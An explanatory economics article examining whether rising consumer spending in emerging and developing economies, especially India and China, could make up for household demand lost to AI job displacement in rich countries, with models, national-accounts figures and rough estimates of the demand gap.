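# Can consumer demand in developing economies make up for income lost to AI in rich ones?

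## What would it mean for developing economies to absorb the lost demand?

AI displacement is the loss of paid work or wages when artificial intelligence does tasks people used to do. It worries economists partly because the people who lose wages are also customers. If displacement is large enough in the advanced economies (the International Monetary Fund's term for high-income countries such as the United States, Japan and most of western Europe), firms there may run short of buyers. One suggestion is that they will find new buyers in the emerging and developing economies, a group that ranges from China and Brazil to the poorest states and has a growing middle class.

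The economists Manoj Pant and Sugandha Huria made a version of this case in 2024 for 360info, a news service that carries articles by academics. They argued that only labour consumes, so higher productivity is pointless without people to buy the output, and managers of international firms therefore look to countries with large and growing populations, especially India. The claim that only labour consumes is too strong, since shareholders also buy things, but they do spend less of each extra dollar than workers. Pant and Huria noted, however, that the minimum salary in Delhi averaged about 17,500 rupees (210 dollars) a month, and they could not say where the purchasing power to drive world growth would come from. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a 2026 column on US senator Bernie Sanders's website, the columnist reports that people involved in AI had no answer when asked who would buy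 its products once millions of jobs had gone.

### Wages, spending and revenue

The worry is based on what textbooks call the circular flow of income. Firms pay households wages, rent, interest and profit. Households spend most of that money on what firms sell, and the revenue pays the next round of wages. Since every payment is one party's spending and another party's income, statisticians can measure an economy by adding up the spending, the income or the value produced. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA (2026), which compiles the American accounts, notes that all three give the same total in principle, but the data sources disagree a little, so BEA records the difference as a "statistical discrepancy".

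When a firm replaces staff with cheaper AI software, the money it spent on their wages goes to its owners, its AI supplier or customers through lower prices. This reduces the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive. The effect on spending depends on each household's marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of an extra dollar of income that it spends. If a clerk would spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and a shareholder 40, moving a dollar from the clerk to the shareholder reduces consumption by 50 cents.

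Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, write this loop as an equation for a single industry. There are N firms, each with L workers on a wage w. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. AI takes over a fraction ᾱ of the jobs, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of the lost wages. Total spending on the product is then

D = A + λwLN[1 − (1 − η)ᾱ]

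where A is custom from outside, from foreigners for instance. With two of their illustrative values, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, every dollar of wages that firms cut takes 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 cents off the industry's sales, and A has to grow by 35 cents to make up for it. The demand gap is the same idea for a whole country: the household spending that disappears when nothing replaces displaced workers' income. The baseline model assumes that owners spend nothing on the product, which enlarges the hole, and economists dispute whether total spending falls at all once owners' spending and investment come into the account.

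### One country's surplus is another's deficit

Economists sort an economy's spending into four parts, which BEA writes as

Y = C + I + G + NX

Y is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces. C is household consumption. I is investment, meaning buildings, equipment, software and changes in inventories. G is what government buys. NX is net exports, or exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because C, I and G include spending on foreign goods, which the country did not produce. The sum of C, I, G and NX is aggregate demand.

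India's national accounts illustrate the identity. *Provisional Estimates of Annual Gross Domestic Product for 2025-26* (2026), from the statistics ministry, MoSPI, puts private consumption at 196.5 trillion rupees, investment at 121.7 trillion (counting stocks and valuables such as gold) and government consumption at 36.9 trillion. Exports were 76.7 trillion and imports 84.4 trillion, so net exports (NX), usually called the trade balance, were minus 7.7 trillion. India therefore ran a trade deficit, buying more from the world than it sold. After a discrepancy of minus 1.1 trillion, GDP was 346.4 trillion.

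Every export is another country's import, so the trade balances of all countries sum to zero, apart from recording errors. For the world as a whole, Y is therefore C + I + G, and no country can raise its net exports unless other countries' net exports fall.

Suppose AI displacement cuts household spending in rich countries by 100 billion dollars a year and nothing at home replaces it. Output there holds steady only if net exports rise by 100 billion. Net exports of the developing economies must then fall by 100 billion, and their output falls too unless their own consumption, investment and government spending rise by the same amount. They would have to spend 100 billion dollars more while producing no more than before, so growth alone would not be enough. If Indian households earn an extra 100 billion by making things for one another and spend it all on those things, India is richer but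 exporters in Ohio gain nothing. Those exporters gain only from the part of the new spending that goes to foreign producers, either directly or through foreign components in Indian goods.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

The claim that developing economies will absorb the lost demand could mean that world spending will hold up, whoever makes the sales, or that rich-country firms will keep their sales by selling to buyers in Jakarta instead of Cleveland. The most demanding meaning is that displaced workers will regain their income.

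These outcomes don't always occur together. A hypothetical American firm sells $10 million of bookkeeping a year, all of it at home, and pays 100 staff $60,000 each. It installs an AI system that does the work of 80 of them for $1 million a year. Other firms do the same, so customers at home have less to spend and the firm's sales there fall to $7 million. Then businesses in Brazil and Indonesia start to buy the service, and the AI serves them at no extra cost.

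| Million dollars a year | Before AI | With AI, home buyers only | With AI and foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales at home | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Sales abroad | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wages | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cost of the AI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other costs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Profit | 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The firm has recovered all its lost sales. World spending has recovered too, provided the foreign buyers would not otherwise have spent their 3 million dollars. The 80 bookkeepers are still 4.8 million dollars a year worse off, because all the new revenue went to profit. Labour's share of the income the firm generates (wages plus profit) has fallen from 86 per cent to 20. The assumption of zero extra cost is a simplification, and a firm that needed ten people to handle Brazilian tax law would pay 600,000 dollars in new wages. But those ten might not include any of the 80, and they may well live in Brazil.

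In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's equation, outside demand, A, also adds the same amount to a firm's revenue however many people it employs. A larger A therefore makes owners richer without changing how many jobs they automate. The baseline model holds output fixed, so extra demand can only raise prices. Extra demand would help workers more if firms hired people to increase output.

Rich-country firms can also keep their sales without exporting anything. Pant and Huria suggest, among other remedies, moving production to where consumers are plentiful through foreign direct investment (building or buying businesses abroad). A car that an American company builds and sells in Chennai counts in India's Y. The company makes the sale, but mostly profit returns to the United States. That profit needs a further step to reach displaced workers, such as a tax on it that pays for benefits, or owners spending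 it on things that people still make.

### Sizing up the other market

Developing economies can make up for the lost demand only if all of these conditions hold. The loss must be small enough for their markets to absorb. Those markets must be large and must grow by more than firms already expected. Their income must not come from the same rich-country shoppers who have stopped buying. They must also have a way to pay foreign sellers.

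Economists compare spending across countries by converting it to a common currency, using one of two exchange rates. The market exchange rate is the price of a currency on the foreign exchange market. The purchasing power parity (PPP) rate is the rate at which money would buy the same amount of goods in both countries. Callen (2018), in *Purchasing Power Parity*, gives a simple example: if a hamburger costs 2 pounds in London and 4 dollars in New York, the PPP rate for hamburgers is 2 dollars to the pound, whatever the market rate is. Statisticians make the same comparison for a large basket of goods and services.

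The research firm World Data Lab counts people as part of the consumer class once they spend about 13 dollars a day at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. In India in 2021, 20.73 rupees bought what one dollar bought in the United States (OECD, 2024), so the threshold was about 270 rupees a day. At the market exchange rate of 73.92 rupees to the dollar, 270 rupees were worth 3.65 dollars. Someone at the threshold therefore lived roughly as an American would on 13 dollars a day, but could buy only 3.65 dollars' worth of goods sold at world prices. These figures are approximate because the PPP rate used here covers the whole economy, and statisticians keep a separate one for household consumption.

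In the OECD's figures, the ratio between the two rates is about 3.6 for India, 3.0 for Indonesia, 2.3 for Brazil, 2.0 for Mexico and 1.6 for China. Most of the difference comes from non-tradable goods and services, such as haircuts and housing, which cost too much to ship or transmit abroad at a profit. A barber in Delhi cuts about as many heads in a day as a barber in Boston but earns less, because lower productivity in Indian factories and offices holds down wages across the economy. This makes haircuts cheap in India, along with much else in daily life.

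In *The Mirage of Market Exchange Rates*, Michael Patra, a former deputy governor of India's central bank, argues that market rates are misleading (Patra 2026). He points out that India's GDP is 4.2 trillion dollars at market rates and 18.9 trillion at PPP, and that India slipped to sixth in the world ranking in 2026 after a year of 7.7 per cent growth, partly because the rupee had fallen. PPP is the better measure of how Indians live, but a foreign firm looking for customers needs to know how many dollars its rupees will buy, and Callen recommends market rates for flows of money between countries. High-income countries produced 63 per cent of world GDP in 2021 at market rates and 46 per cent at PPP, according to the World Bank's *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights*.

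### Where the customers' income comes from

Exporters in rich countries now want to sell to households in developing economies, and many of those households owe their income indirectly to earlier exports to rich countries. Export-led growth was the usual route out of poverty in the last seventy years. The FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) traces it from Japan to South Korea and Taiwan and then to coastal China.

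Export-led growth starts in a country where most people work small farms and produce little. A garment factory pays them somewhat more than they earn farming, but still a fraction of a German or American wage, so its shirts are cheaper than those made in rich countries. The essay *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, in AI Frontiers, calls this labour arbitrage and describes it as central to South Korea's rise. The factory's neighbours are too poor to buy many shirts, but it can sell to richer customers abroad. Large orders pay for better machines, and the firm learns from demanding buyers how to make better products. Wages rise as factories compete for workers, who spend the money on housing, school fees and restaurant meals, which provides income for people outside the export industries. Some countries then start selling office services abroad too. The United Nations University's *Algorithm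 Divide* mentions call centres and data entry in India, the Philippines and Kenya.

Selling to rich countries brought developing economies more than income. Goldberg and Ruta (2026) observe in *The Narrowing Path* that standard trade models predict only modest gains from opening up to trade, far less than South Korea achieved. They attribute the difference to slower effects: large foreign markets let firms grow to an efficient size, exporters learned from their buyers and suppliers, and trade agreements held governments to reforms. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, likewise say that rising demand from advanced economies complemented the changes that fast-growing countries made at home.

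The proposed remedy is therefore partly circular. Some of what a displaced American stops buying came from Vietnam or Mexico, so a fall in rich-country spending reduces incomes in the countries that are supposed to offset it. AI may also weaken these countries' route to higher incomes by cheaply doing the work they used to win with cheap labour. Firms could bring back work they had moved abroad (reshoring) or replace foreign call centres with AI. The route was already weakening before AI in many newer industrialisers, where manufacturing's share of jobs or output had peaked early and at low incomes, a pattern economists call premature deindustrialisation.

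### Paying the foreign seller

An Indian household pays in rupees, but an American software company wants dollars. The current account shows where those dollars come from. It covers the trade balance, cross-border income such as interest and profits, and transfers, mostly money that migrants send home. On MoSPI's figures, India had a trade deficit of 7.7 trillion rupees and received net transfers from abroad of about 12 trillion. Transfers like these let a country import more than it exports year after year without much strain. When the current account as a whole is in deficit, the country has to borrow from foreigners, sell them assets such as land and shares, or run down its central bank's reserves of foreign currency.

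Lenders will lend only so much, and reserves run out. Economists call the resulting limit on growth the external constraint. A country can grow only as fast as it can earn or borrow the foreign currency to pay for the extra imports that growth brings. In a country close to that limit, millions of households may want an American product and have enough rupees to buy it. As they all try to buy it, the dollar gets more expensive in rupees, so does the product, and many of them go without.

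## Does total spending fall when AI cuts wages in rich countries?

Developing economies have a shortfall to make up only if AI displacement lowers total spending in rich countries. It might not, because whoever gains the money firms save on wages can spend it. Economists disagree about how much of it the recipients would spend, and how soon.

### Why firms would lay off their own customers

Managers may go ahead with layoffs that shrink their own market, even though they know that workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain that a firm keeps everything it saves on a layoff, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

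Suppose a job pays $100 and AI can do it for $30, so the firm saves s = $70. With the illustrative values from the previous section, the worker recovers $30 of the lost wage and the industry loses sales of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that made the cut saves $70 but bears only $5 of the $35 loss. Its rivals bear the other $30.

Firms in the model still stop short of automating everything, because some jobs are harder to hand over than others. Fitting AI into the next job costs kα, where α is the fraction of jobs already automated and k measures the difficulty. A firm carries on until this cost uses up its gain from one more job, s − ℓ/N, so it automates a fraction

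α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

Firms acting together would count the whole $35 and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. If k is $100, the results are as follows.

| | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income, per cent of the old wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms acting together | 35% | +$6.13 | 75.5 |
| Seven firms, each for itself | 65% | +$1.63 | 54.5 |
| Very many firms | 70% | $0 | 51 |

In an industry with very many firms, automation runs at twice the rate that would maximize the firms' combined profit, a measure that ignores workers' losses. The owners end up no richer than if nobody had bought any AI. A firm that held back alone would lose its own cost savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs, so even managers who see this have no reason to stop.

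The doubling depends heavily on the values chosen. If displaced workers recovered 80 cents of each lost dollar instead of 30, ℓ would be $10, and many firms would automate 70 per cent of jobs when the best share was 60 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this pattern to appear.

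### What foreign customers would change

Purchases by foreign buyers add to A, the model's term for outside spending. A higher A makes owners richer but does not slow automation, because A does not appear in the formula for α. With very many firms, the industry's sales fall by $24.50 for every original job. If households in Brazil and Indonesia bought exactly that much more, sales would recover fully, but firms would still automate 70 per cent of jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make this argument about a universal basic income, which also adds to A, and it applies equally to exports.

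Two changes to the model make foreign demand slightly harmful to workers. The first lets new firms enter the industry when sales rise, so each firm bears a smaller share of the demand it destroys by automating. Going from seven firms to fourteen raises the automated share from 65 per cent to 67.5. The second lets AI produce more per task than a person does, so a firm that automates faster than its rivals takes a larger share of the industry's sales. Extra foreign demand makes that share worth more, which increases the incentive to automate. Both effects come from a model with one industry and one period, and no one has measured them. They are still a reason to doubt that buyers in developing countries would slow layoffs, even if those buyers kept firms in business.

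### Where the missing wages go

The basic model leaves out spending by owners and by the AI supplier, which receives the other $30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add owners' spending in an extension. If owners spend a fraction η̂ of their profit on the product, the loss per automated job falls from ℓ to ℓ − η̂s. If they spend 20 cents of each dollar of profit, the loss falls from $35 to $21, and at 50 cents it disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners spend that much.

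Their test is stricter than it would be for a whole economy, where owners' spending on other industries' products also supports incomes. In the same example of a $100 job, a worker who recovers $30 and spends 90 cents of each dollar on all goods together spends $63 less. Owners and the AI supplier gain $100 between them, so total spending holds up if they spend at least 63 cents of each dollar on anything, including new buildings and machines. If they consume 40 cents, as the shareholder did in the earlier example, investment has to make up the other 23 cents.

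Lower prices help too. If competition forces firms to pass the $70 on to customers, it reaches people who spend more of it than shareholders do, and each dollar they spend buys more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their welfare measure understates this gain in actual consumption because it counts dollars.

Owners lend or invest the income they don't spend. When savers offer to lend more than borrowers want, interest rates tend to fall, and cheaper loans make it worthwhile to build more houses and factories. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate. This works less well when rates are already close to zero, or when firms doubt that anyone would buy a new factory's output. Governments can then borrow the idle savings and spend them, and unemployment benefits do some of this automatically.

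*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, imagines all these channels failing together. It is presented as a scenario, not a prediction, and takes the form of a memo written in June 2028. In the scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. Companies cut staff and put part of the savings into better AI, which lets them cut more staff. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs, where they push down other people's pay. One product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. The memo describes the process as having "no natural brake". Developing countries are hit too, as India's software exporters lose their contracts and the rupee falls 18 per cent in four months.

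Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed the essay for that week's dip in share prices. Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), and Fortune (2026) judged that Flight had dismantled the essay's story. According to the blog post *The Convergence Problem*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, and the economics writer Noah Smith called it "just a scary story".

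The essay's weakest idea is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. All output is somebody's income, by the accounting identity in the previous section, so what matters is who receives the income and what they do with it. In Citrini Research's own example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Wages have fallen by $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million to profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the recipients save more of that money than anyone wants to borrow. The big cloud companies in the scenario also go on spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which is demand for somebody's work. A slump could still happen if the professionals cut back sharply and the AI companies' spending didn't grow enough to compensate, but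 the essay includes no arithmetic to show that this would happen.

### A model that can go either way

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares the long-run state of an economy with and without automation. Households in the model differ in skill and wealth, and can save against the risk of losing their skilled status. Prices adjust until every market clears, so a slump caused by too little spending can't occur in this model. Consumption can still fall if the economy produces less or puts more of its output to other uses.

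Consumption falls to 49 per cent of its level without automation in Bayraktar's bad scenario, but rises to 118 per cent in the good one. The bad scenario is deliberately harsh. Low-skilled workers lose 78 per cent of their pay, automation makes it harder for them to move up, and AI makes old equipment obsolete so fast that the share of capital needing replacement each period rises from 6 to 19 per cent. Consumption falls more than output, which drops by 22 per cent, because much of the remaining output goes into replacing equipment. In the good scenario, AI raises productivity more and threatens fewer low-skilled jobs, and little equipment becomes obsolete.

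Bayraktar offers neither set of assumptions as a forecast, and interprets the bad case differently in the two versions of *The Demand Externality of Automation* (2026). In the May draft, Bayraktar concluded that firms could automate too much. In the July revision, Bayraktar withdraws that judgment about efficiency and warns against attributing the fall in consumption to weak demand alone. Bayraktar finds that households can end up consuming much less even in an economy with no shortage of spending. Foreign buyers could not fix that, because the cause would be on the production side.

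### Re-employment, ownership and policy

Re-employment matters a great deal in both models. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's equation, it is part of η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover. If η passes 1 because AI moves people into better-paid work, ℓ turns negative, which means each layoff eventually adds to sales and firms automate too little. They doubt this will happen, because workers who lost jobs in earlier upheavals suffered large, lasting cuts in earnings. But that evidence covers the people who lost jobs, and total spending also depends on new jobs that go to others, such as young people starting work in occupations that did not exist before.

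Bayraktar tests the same thing by holding automation fixed in the bad scenario and changing only how people move between low-skilled and high-skilled work. Consumption is 49 per cent of what it would be without AI when automation pushes people towards low-skilled work, 71 per cent when it has no effect on their movement, and 93 per cent when AI helps them move into high-skilled work. The assumption that automation pushes people towards low-skilled work, which Bayraktar does not present as an empirical fact, accounts for a little over two fifths of the lost consumption.

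Total consumption depends more on which households own capital than on how much of the profit from automation reaches domestic households. In Bayraktar's bad scenario, raising the share that reaches them from zero to 60 per cent increases total consumption by only 1.5 per cent. Most of that money goes to people who already own capital, and rich households spend little of an extra dollar of wealth. The richest tenth of American households hold 87 per cent of corporate shares and mutual funds. Using Federal Reserve estimates of how much each income group spends out of extra wealth, Bayraktar calculates that a dollar of AI gains in share prices leads to about 1.6 cents of extra consumption.

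Bayraktar then weighs this against wage effects and places the current American economy just inside the worse of the two scenarios. For each dollar of AI gains, shareholders' spending and wider wage gains add 2.1 cents to demand, while exposed workers' losses subtract 2.5. But Bayraktar acknowledges that the 2.5 cents for losses and the 0.5 cents for wage gains are assumptions. A wage gain above 0.9 cents would make the net effect positive, so the exercise helps identify which numbers economists need but provides very little evidence of where the economy is.

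In Bayraktar's good scenario, total consumption rises by 18 per cent, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 per cent less than they would without automation. Those households would still need help, even though exporters would have plenty of customers.

Some policies hold up spending, while others slow layoffs. A basic income gives people money to spend but leaves each firm's reason to automate intact. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax on profits doesn't slow automation either, since it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm decides. A tax on each automated job does slow it, and with seven firms the right rate in the example above is $30, the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that a country acting alone might drive the automation abroad. Governments that only want to prevent a slump can leave automation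 alone and replace the lost income with ordinary benefits or retraining that raises η.

### Building data centres as a source of demand

Up to late 2026, AI has added to spending in the United States, mainly through construction and equipment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or 840 billion dollars a year. He ran the part of this above its earlier trend, 1.3 per cent of GDP, through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026 and cut the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. He assumed that the United States imports three quarters of the extra investment, and imports add nothing to American output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that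 in the first three quarters of 2025 the boom gave a large boost to demand and a smaller one to GDP growth.

Rising share prices during the boom have made shareholders richer, and some have spent more. Including this spending, Furman estimates that GDP is 0.6 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been and unemployment 0.3 points lower. So stock-market gains this large do raise spending, even if shareholders spend only a few cents of each dollar they gain. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch.

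Imported equipment also adds to world demand, because a factory somewhere makes it. World spending has therefore risen by closer to the full 1.3 per cent of American GDP than to 0.3, minus some other spending that the boom has displaced. Furman points out that the American economy was already at full employment by the Federal Reserve's standards. Extra demand in that state raises interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent.

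Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects investment in the buildout to average 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railway or telecoms booms. The capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet is on course to pass 800 billion dollars in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash from their operations. Pessimists fear that the owners of AI will hoard their income, but these owners are spending more than they earn and borrowing the difference.

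Data-centre investment is not a secure substitute for wages, though. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell AI services, mostly to firms that need customers of their own. If displacement cut those customers' incomes, investors would have less reason to keep building just when the economy most needed their spending. Furman simulated the data-centre boom ending together with the loss of the AI stock gains, and found that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That would not be a recession, although Furman warns that this is only one model.

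### How much labour income has gone so far

The layoffs that firms attribute to AI are serious for the workers affected but too small to reduce total spending much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and more than 100,000 layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, over half of which employers attributed mainly to AI. Those 100,000 layoffs equal less than 0.1 per cent of American employment, and some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

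In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider evidence, mostly up to June 2026, for the Federal Reserve Board. They describe AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and expect most of the change to come later.

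Young workers are the main group for whom researchers have found clear declines in employment. Meng and Chen (2026) collect the estimates in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19 per cent gap in employment for Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Part of that gap opened before generative AI arrived, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Young workers in such jobs also lost ground in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when AI could not have been the cause. In Denmark, the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI.

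Studies of workers of all ages mostly find no clear decline in the jobs most exposed to AI. Meng and Chen examined how large a decline these results could rule out. American workers report that generative AI saves them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their working hours, so Meng and Chen calculated a benchmark for the case in which employers cut employment by the full amount of time saved. For one widely cited comparison, the benchmark is a response of 0.36 on their scale, and the data are consistent with a response of up to 0.39. For another, the figures are 0.35 and 0.45. The studies that found no effect therefore can't rule out that all the saved time has become lost jobs, but they can't show that any of it has. Use of AI is still so limited that even the full loss would be hard to detect.

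The evidence from the labour share is no clearer. Bayraktar reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, when hourly pay fell 0.5 per cent after inflation while productivity rose. These figures are consistent with income shifting from workers to owners. But the American labour share began to fall around 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT, and one quarter of data cannot separate AI's effect from that of older causes.

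The hours that AI saves workers give a rough upper limit on the labour income lost so far. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, at average pay, and nobody had found other work, American labour income would be 1.4 to 2.2 per cent lower. At a labour share of 54 per cent, that is about 1 per cent of output. The figure could be higher, because surveys of workers miss AI that runs without a worker. But the true loss is probably much smaller, since most saved time goes into other work or a slightly easier day. The loss is too small for economists to detect in the national totals, and over the same period AI investment and the stock boom added about 0.6 per cent to American GDP.

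## How large is emerging-market consumption beside the gap?

If AI displacement grows enough to reduce household spending in rich countries, whether households elsewhere could make up the difference depends first on how much they spend now. That amount in dollars varies greatly with the exchange rate used to convert it.

### What households spend now

World household consumption was 55.97 trillion dollars in 2022, according to Macrotrends' *World Consumer Spending 1970-2025*. 2022 is the latest year for which Macrotrends' *Consumer Spending by Country*, a copy of the World Bank's series from national accounts, has a figure for every large economy.

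| Household consumption in 2022, market exchange rates | Trillion dollars | Per cent of world |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.5 | 31 |
| Other advanced economies | 16.7 | 30 |
| China | 6.9 | 12 |
| India | 2.1 | 4 |
| Other emerging and developing economies | 12.8 | 23 |

The second row totals the countries the IMF classes as advanced, and the last row is what remains of the world total. Emerging and developing economies together spent 21.8 trillion dollars, or 39 per cent of the world total. India's 1.4 billion people spent about as much as Germany's 84 million. World Bank figures for 2024 are 19.8 trillion dollars for the United States, 7.5 trillion for China and 2.4 trillion for India. China's total would be larger if its households did not consume such a small share of the country's output.

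The three countries' totals are much closer at purchasing power parity. In NationStat's *Despesa de consumo final de domicílios e ISFLSH, PPC (int$ atual)*, another copy of the World Bank's data, the American total for 2024 is still 19.8 trillion international dollars, but China's rises to 15.2 trillion and India's to 10.2 trillion.

Cheap services, like the haircuts in Delhi, account for most of the difference. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, education cost about seven times as much in North America as in South Asia. Machinery and equipment, which are traded internationally, were the only category whose price in sub-Saharan Africa was not well below the world average. A family in Delhi might pay 1,000 dollars a year, at the market exchange rate, for lessons that would cost 7,000 in Boston. PPP values those lessons at close to 7,000 dollars, but if the family gave them up to buy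 American software, it would have only 1,000 dollars to spend.

India's 10.2 trillion dollars therefore measures how much its households consume, while 2.4 trillion is closer to what they could buy from abroad. Even that is an upper limit, because the rupee would fall long before households spent that much abroad.

Forecasts of when Asia will overtake the West also depend on the exchange rates used. World Data Lab's *After the Oil Price Shock*, a summary of its 2026 outlook, forecasts that consumers in emerging Asia will outspend those in all the advanced economies from about 2027, at PPP. Euromonitor's *Global Overview of Income and Expenditure* forecasts that Asia-Pacific, which includes Japan, will not pass even North America until the mid-2030s. Euromonitor, a market research firm, must be using something close to market rates, because at PPP China and India already outspend the United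 States and Canada by about 4 trillion dollars.

### The size of the gap

A rough estimate of the demand gap needs four numbers:

gap = labour income × share lost × share not replaced × propensity to consume

Labour income in the advanced economies is about 38 trillion dollars a year. This estimate starts from World Data Lab's *The Next Decade of Spending* (2026), which puts consumer spending worldwide at 70 trillion dollars a year. Households consume about 58 per cent of world output, so output is roughly 120 trillion. *High emerging market savings rates will have global impact for decades*, by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, puts the emerging markets' share of output at 41 per cent in 2025, which leaves about 71 trillion for the advanced economies. Workers there receive 38 trillion of that if the American labour share of 54 per cent holds elsewhere.

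Assume that AI removes 10 per cent of this income, and that new jobs and benefits replace 30 per cent of the loss, the illustrative value from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Assume also that workers would have spent 80 cents of each lost dollar, which is fairly high for earnings before tax. Then

38 trillion × 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.1 trillion dollars a year

If emerging and developing economies still account for 39 per cent of world consumption, their households now spend about 27 trillion dollars a year. To maintain world spending, they would have to spend 2.1 trillion dollars a year more than they otherwise would, or about 8 per cent, for as long as the gap lasted.

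Keeping up the sales of rich-country firms would take a far larger rise in consumption, because most of each extra dollar that households in developing economies spend goes to local landlords, farmers and shopkeepers. If 10 cents of it reaches firms in rich countries, consumption has to rise by ten times the gap, or 21 trillion dollars. That is nearly 80 per cent of what these households spend today. In practice the rise needed would be a little smaller, since some of what displaced workers stop buying would have come from developing countries.

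| Assumption changed | Gap, trillion dollars a year | Gap as per cent of emerging-market consumption | Extra consumption needed if 10 per cent reaches rich-country firms, trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 8 | 21 |
| AI removes 2 per cent of labour income | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI removes 20 per cent of labour income | 4.3 | 16 | 43 |
| New jobs and benefits replace half the loss | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |
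| Workers would have spent 60 cents of each dollar | 1.6 | 6 | 16 |
| Owners and AI suppliers spend 40 cents of each dollar they gain | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |

The share of income lost matters most, and it is also the figure economists know least about. The hours AI has saved so far in the United States imply an upper limit of about 2 per cent there. If the loss were 20 per cent, rich-country firms could keep their sales only if emerging-market households more than doubled their spending. The last row allows for spending by those who receive the money firms save on wages. If they spent 56 cents of each dollar instead of 40, there would be no gap.

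The 10 per cent share that reaches rich-country firms is also an assumption, and a higher share would considerably reduce the extra spending needed. At 25 per cent, emerging-market households would need to raise their spending by 8.5 trillion dollars, just under a third of what they spend now.

A gap that opened over ten years would be easier to fill. Euromonitor reports that consumer spending in Asia-Pacific grew by 4.5 per cent after inflation in 2025. Suppose that, without the gap, consumption in all emerging and developing economies and labour income in rich countries would both grow at that rate. To fill the gap in world spending, emerging-market consumption would have to grow by about 5.3 per cent a year, which is difficult but imaginable. To fill the gap in rich-country firms' sales, it would have to grow by 10.7 per cent a year and almost triple in a decade.

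### Growth that forecasters already expect

World Data Lab projects that 113 million people will join the consumer class in 2026, 61 per cent of them in India and China, and that world consumer spending will rise by 2.9 trillion dollars. At first sight, that one-year rise would more than cover a gap of 2.1 trillion dollars.

But the 2.9 trillion is already in the forecast. Suppose forecasters expect rich-country households to spend 43 trillion dollars next year and emerging-market households 27 trillion, a total of 70. If layoffs cut the rich-country figure to 41 and emerging-market households spend 27 as expected, the total falls to 68. The 70 already included whatever growth took emerging-market spending to 27, so only spending above 27 would offset the loss.

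The 2.9 trillion is also a worldwide figure in PPP dollars, so it includes new spending by Americans and Germans and values a rupee by what it buys in India. World Data Lab publishes other totals on a different basis. Its *Projecting the future of emerging markets* (2026), for example, projects that world spending by people aged 15 and over will rise from 61 trillion dollars in 2026 to 101 trillion in 2036. That is growth of 5.1 per cent a year, close to the 4.9 per cent for all consumer spending in World Data Lab's *Gaming's next growth phase is bigger, but harder to monetize* (2026), which uses nominal dollars (market exchange rates, including inflation).

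| World Data Lab's figure | Who it covers | Price basis |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million new consumers in 2026 | People of all ages, worldwide | Line of 13 dollars a day at 2021 PPP |
| 2.9 trillion dollars of new spending in 2026 | All households, worldwide | 2021 PPP |
| 101.3 trillion dollars of spending in 2027 | All households, worldwide | 2021 PPP |
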